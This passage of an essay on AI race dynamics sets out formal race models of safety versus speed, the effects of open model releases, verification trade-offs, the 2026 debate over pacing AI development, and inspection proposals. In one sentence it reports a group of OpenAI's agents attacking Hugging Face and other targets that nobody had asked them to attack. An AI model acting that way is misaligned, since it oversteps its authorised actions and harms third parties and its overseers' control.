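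Fearon also described a cause of war that information does not remove. A country that expects a rival to overtake it may attack while it is still stronger, because the rival cannot make a binding promise not to exploit its future advantage. A series of increasingly capable releases could therefore keep other countries from misjudging the releasing country's current strength and still make them more afraid of its future strength.

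### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses a different danger, an accident caused by whoever wins the race. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

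The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues worked out how much safety each team would choose if all of them acted in their own interest, under three conditions. For two teams, the results are:

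- If nobody knows any team's capability, including its own, both choose s = µ/(2e), or complete safety if that exceeds 1.
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(1 + e), again up to 1. Weak teams take the most risk.
- If everybody knows everything, the stronger team wins with s = Δ/e, up to 1, where Δ is its lead in capability.

The last result follows from what the weaker team could gain by lowering its safety. To overtake a leader with safety s, it would have to drop its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff would equal that lower safety level. If it accepts defeat, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The leader can raise its safety only until these two payoffs are equal, at s = Δ/e, before the weaker team does better by overtaking it.

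Suppose µ = 2, e = 0.5 and the leader's capability is 1.2. If the leader knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 1.2/1.5 = 0.8, so the chance of disaster is 20 percent. If it learns that its rival's capability is 0.4, it has a lead of 0.8 and can be completely safe. If it learns that the rival's capability is 0.9, its lead is only 0.3, its safety falls to 0.6 and the chance of disaster doubles to 40 percent.

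So the same knowledge can calm or sharpen the race, depending on how close the rival turns out to be. The table gives the average chance of disaster over all the capabilities two teams might have, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Setting | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide range of capability, strong enmity (µ = 2, e = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
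| Wide range, moderate enmity (µ = 2, e = 0.5) | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Narrow range, moderate enmity (µ = 0.5, e = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, but it is not always highest when everyone's capability is public. When capability varies little, teams that know only their own take enormous risks, because a team that skimps on safety can easily overtake a stronger one. Armstrong and colleagues noted this exception, although they wrote in their paper's summary only that more information increases the danger.

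### When luck can decide the winner

In that race the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues made the outcome uncertain. If each state's performance k is its capability minus its safety, then

chance that state 1 wins = e^(m·k₁) ÷ (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

The parameter m measures how decisive a lead is. If two states are level and one lowers its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises from 50 percent to 52 percent when m = 1, 65 percent when m = 6 and 88 percent when m = 20.

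Public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive and enmity is high. With an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, the race is safer if both states know each other's capability, as long as decisiveness (m) is below 6. When luck plays a large part, a state gains little by cutting corners on safety. As leads become less decisive, two states that know they are equally capable raise their safety quickly, while states that know only their own capability adjust more slowly.

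Openness may also add little risk when m is above 6. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49 percent with these settings, whether knowledge of capabilities is public or private. If capabilities range up to 2 instead of 1.44, the risk is 38 percent with public knowledge and 30 percent with private. Public knowledge therefore does the most harm when states differ widely in ability, a small lead decides the race, and each state dreads the other's victory.

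Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with four historical cases.

| | Rivals close together | Leader far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities private | South Africa's secret nuclear programme: low risk | Race for intercontinental missiles: high risk |
| Capabilities public | Space race after Sputnik: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

Emery-Xu and colleagues chose the cases to illustrate the theory, not to test it. They mention other possible explanations, such as that countries like Brazil may have stayed in the treaty because they feared punishment or wanted civilian nuclear technology. The pattern also depends on how a laggard reacts to being far behind. In their summary of a related model, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A country that badly fears losing may gamble because it can't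 win any other way.

Nobody can measure m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states probably believe it is high when they expect fast progress, and many developers now expect fast progress. Bauschard (2026) disputes how much a lead would be worth, asking in *The Race to What?* how a marginal advantage in AI models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If governments shared this doubt, their enmity, as the models define it, would be lower, and openness would be less dangerous.

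### Why an open release is a special case

Both theories assume that public knowledge is complete. A release establishes only a rival's minimum capability, so it can prove that the rival is close but not that it is far behind. In the example above, a leader at 1.2 that downloads a rival's model at 0.9 knows that its lead is at most 0.3. If the published model is only at 0.4, the leader can't be sure of a lead of 0.8, because the rival may have something better. Open releases therefore provide alarming information more reliably than reassuring information.

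This problem is smaller when a company has strong reasons to publish its best work. DeepSeek's V4 reassured some Americans in April 2026 because few of them thought DeepSeek was hiding a much stronger model. In late 2026, MiniMax and DeepSeek announced arrangements for withholding models or their skills, which makes such reassurance weaker.

A release also gives rivals the technology, whereas in both theories a team that learns about its rival gains no capability. Suppose the leader, at 1.2, publishes a model worth 0.9, which its rival can use to rise from 0.4 to 0.9. The lead falls from 0.8 to 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 40 percent. When the follower publishes, as Chinese companies have usually done, the leader gains much less, but other developers can catch up with the follower. With µ = 2 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster under public knowledge is 23 percent with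 two teams and 45 percent with five. That increase overstates the effect of a release, since most countries that download Kimi K3 lack the chips to join the race as equals.

A leader could trade its technology instead of giving it away. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. A developer that has already published its discoveries has received no promise of restraint and can no longer trade them for one.

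Companies, not states, make most decisions about safety testing. In Armstrong and colleagues' theory, the leading team's safety depends on its lead over the second-best team, whatever country that team is in. If OpenAI and Anthropic hold the first two places, a strong Chinese model in third place doesn't change how cautious the leader can be without losing its lead. It could still change what the US government requires of them. David Sacks, for example, cited China's progress as a reason to avoid heavy regulation. An open release may therefore weaken safety more through politics than through the companies' own calculations.

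### Enough transparency to reassure

If release reveals too little, rivals could agree to reveal more. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) explains why they seldom do. An arms agreement needs enough monitoring to show that each side is complying, but that monitoring can expose weaknesses the other side could exploit in a war. If proving compliance requires more transparency than a country can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even if both sides would prefer to spend less on weapons.

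One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors had to go deep into Iraq's military and security system to confirm that it no longer had banned weapons, and what they saw there could also help an enemy attack the country. Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in the arms competition between the world wars and in the Cold War.

AI makes the trade-off between verification and secrecy harder in one respect. An inspector can count missiles without acquiring one, but a person with access to a model's weights might copy them, and one who reads the training code learns methods that took months to develop. An open release exposes one model completely but proves nothing about the developer's others. Companies accept this exposure because they choose which model to publish. They would not have the same choice under an agreement meant to show that they had nothing better.

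### The argument over slowing down

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, took up the idea in September for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

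Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies would coordinate on standards and limits, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected a complete pause, partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first.

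Estimates of China's lag became evidence in this dispute. On the forum LessWrong, Abu Baker (2026) argued that American companies could slow down for about a month without losing the lead, because China was further behind than a well-known scenario had predicted. Another user pointed out that the scenario had predicted a lag of about six months for mid-2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro also came about six months after the first American model to score higher on Epoch AI's index. Abu Baker accepted the correction but kept the conclusion.

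A lag of several months does seem long enough for a one-month slowdown. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, thinks making advanced AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China to slow down for longer.

Both arguments treat the lead as a stock of time that the United States can spend. As tilmanr and Schaeffer argue, the present lag is a poor guide to that, because the part of China's progress that depends on American inputs would slow too. Suppose China now keeps pace with the United States, a share h of its progress is home-grown, and the rest rises and falls with American progress. If the United States slows to a fraction a of its normal speed, then

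months until China catches up = present lead ÷ (h × (1 − a))

This estimate assumes an American lead of four months, measured in progress at the normal American speed. With American companies at half speed, China would catch up in 8 months if all its progress were home-grown, and in 16 months if half were. American companies could stay at half speed for three years without losing their lead only if less than a quarter of China's progress were home-grown. The estimate should also start from the internal lag, which no public test measures.

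*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for American restraint, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse methods to steal. But the effect depends on China not finding substitutes. A long slowdown would give it time to build more chips and train its own researchers, which would raise h.

Parrack thinks a lead in months matters less than a lead in computing power. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese one, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. It could then match the Chinese laboratory's research speed with less than a third of its own computing power and use the rest for safety and for serving customers. The advantage in computing power would let an American company regain a lead it had used up.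 Parrack admits that the lead is illusory if China can steal the weights or copy the methods, and a slowdown would also give companies time to improve their security.

Even a modest slowdown could erase much of the American lead over China. In November Amodei suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a much stronger model to develop the next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, though these estimates are very uncertain. If China did not slow down at all, the delay in automating white-collar work would use up most or all of a four-month lead.

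Commentators who roughly agree on the lag still disagree about policy. Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that people who expect pacing to let China win misjudge what Beijing can do. Leavy (2026) argues against slowing in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* accepts a slowdown only if China also shows restraint.

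China has reason to distrust the American debate over slowing AI. An American who says the United States can slow down because it is ahead also implies that it would stay ahead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to refuse any agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants Washington to be ready to use threats to encourage a mutual deal. According to Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), Chinese experts said that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with its own interest in promoting that view, but Salib's reasoning makes it plausible that officials in Beijing share it.

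A slowdown would also make public comparisons misleading. If American companies released models later while Chinese companies kept their schedule, each new Chinese release would look closer to the frontier than it was. The US government would have to tolerate a shrinking gap between the two countries' public models, perhaps for years, and a single release like K3 could make it unwilling to continue.

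### What inspection could add

In the race theories, disasters come from low safety, and people who download a model learn little about how carefully its makers work. In the earlier example, the leader has a capability of 1.2, its rival has 0.9, and enmity is 0.5. If they race, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and expects a payoff of 0.6, while the rival expects 0.3. Both would gain if they promised complete safety, with the leader expecting 1 and the rival 0.5. But the rival could then cheat by cutting its safety to just under 0.7, which would win it the race and a payoff of almost 0.7. Knowing each other's capability exactly doesn't prevent this, so to keep the agreement, the leader has to be able to check the rival's safety.

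Amodei's evaluators would do this inside American companies. With roughly the same access as employees, they would report incidents and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Lifland and colleagues want auditors to check how companies divide their computing power. In one version, at least 70 percent would go to serving customers and 25 percent to safety research whose code and results the company publishes, leaving no more than 5 percent for private work on stronger models. Outside testers would also run private benchmarks on unreleased models.

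These proposals are mainly domestic, though Lifland and colleagues think similar methods could work internationally. The table compares what a rival government could learn from each kind of access.

| What the rival wants to know | Open release | Agreed tests of unreleased models | Inspectors inside the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's best model | A minimum | Yes, if the developer submits its best | Yes, unless the developer hides it elsewhere |
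| How far the developer weakened a public model | No | Yes, by testing both versions | Yes |
| How much computing goes into new models | No | No | Yes, at the sites they can enter |
| How carefully the developer works | Very little | Partly | Yes |
| What the rival could copy | The whole model | Little, if it receives only scores | Possibly weights and methods |

Tests agreed on by both countries look like the most promising compromise under Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. Testers whom both sides trust could run held-out questions on each country's strongest models and report only the scores, so neither government would see the other's weights or code. Scores on hacking tests would still be sensitive. A developer could submit its second-best model, so the testers would need some way to check what other models it had trained.

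Confirming that a country has no stronger model would raise the security problem again, because inspectors would have to account for most of its large computing clusters, including any that serve the military. Neither government has agreed to anything close to this. In September 2026 the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which lets each side explain an accident but gives it no way to check the other's account.
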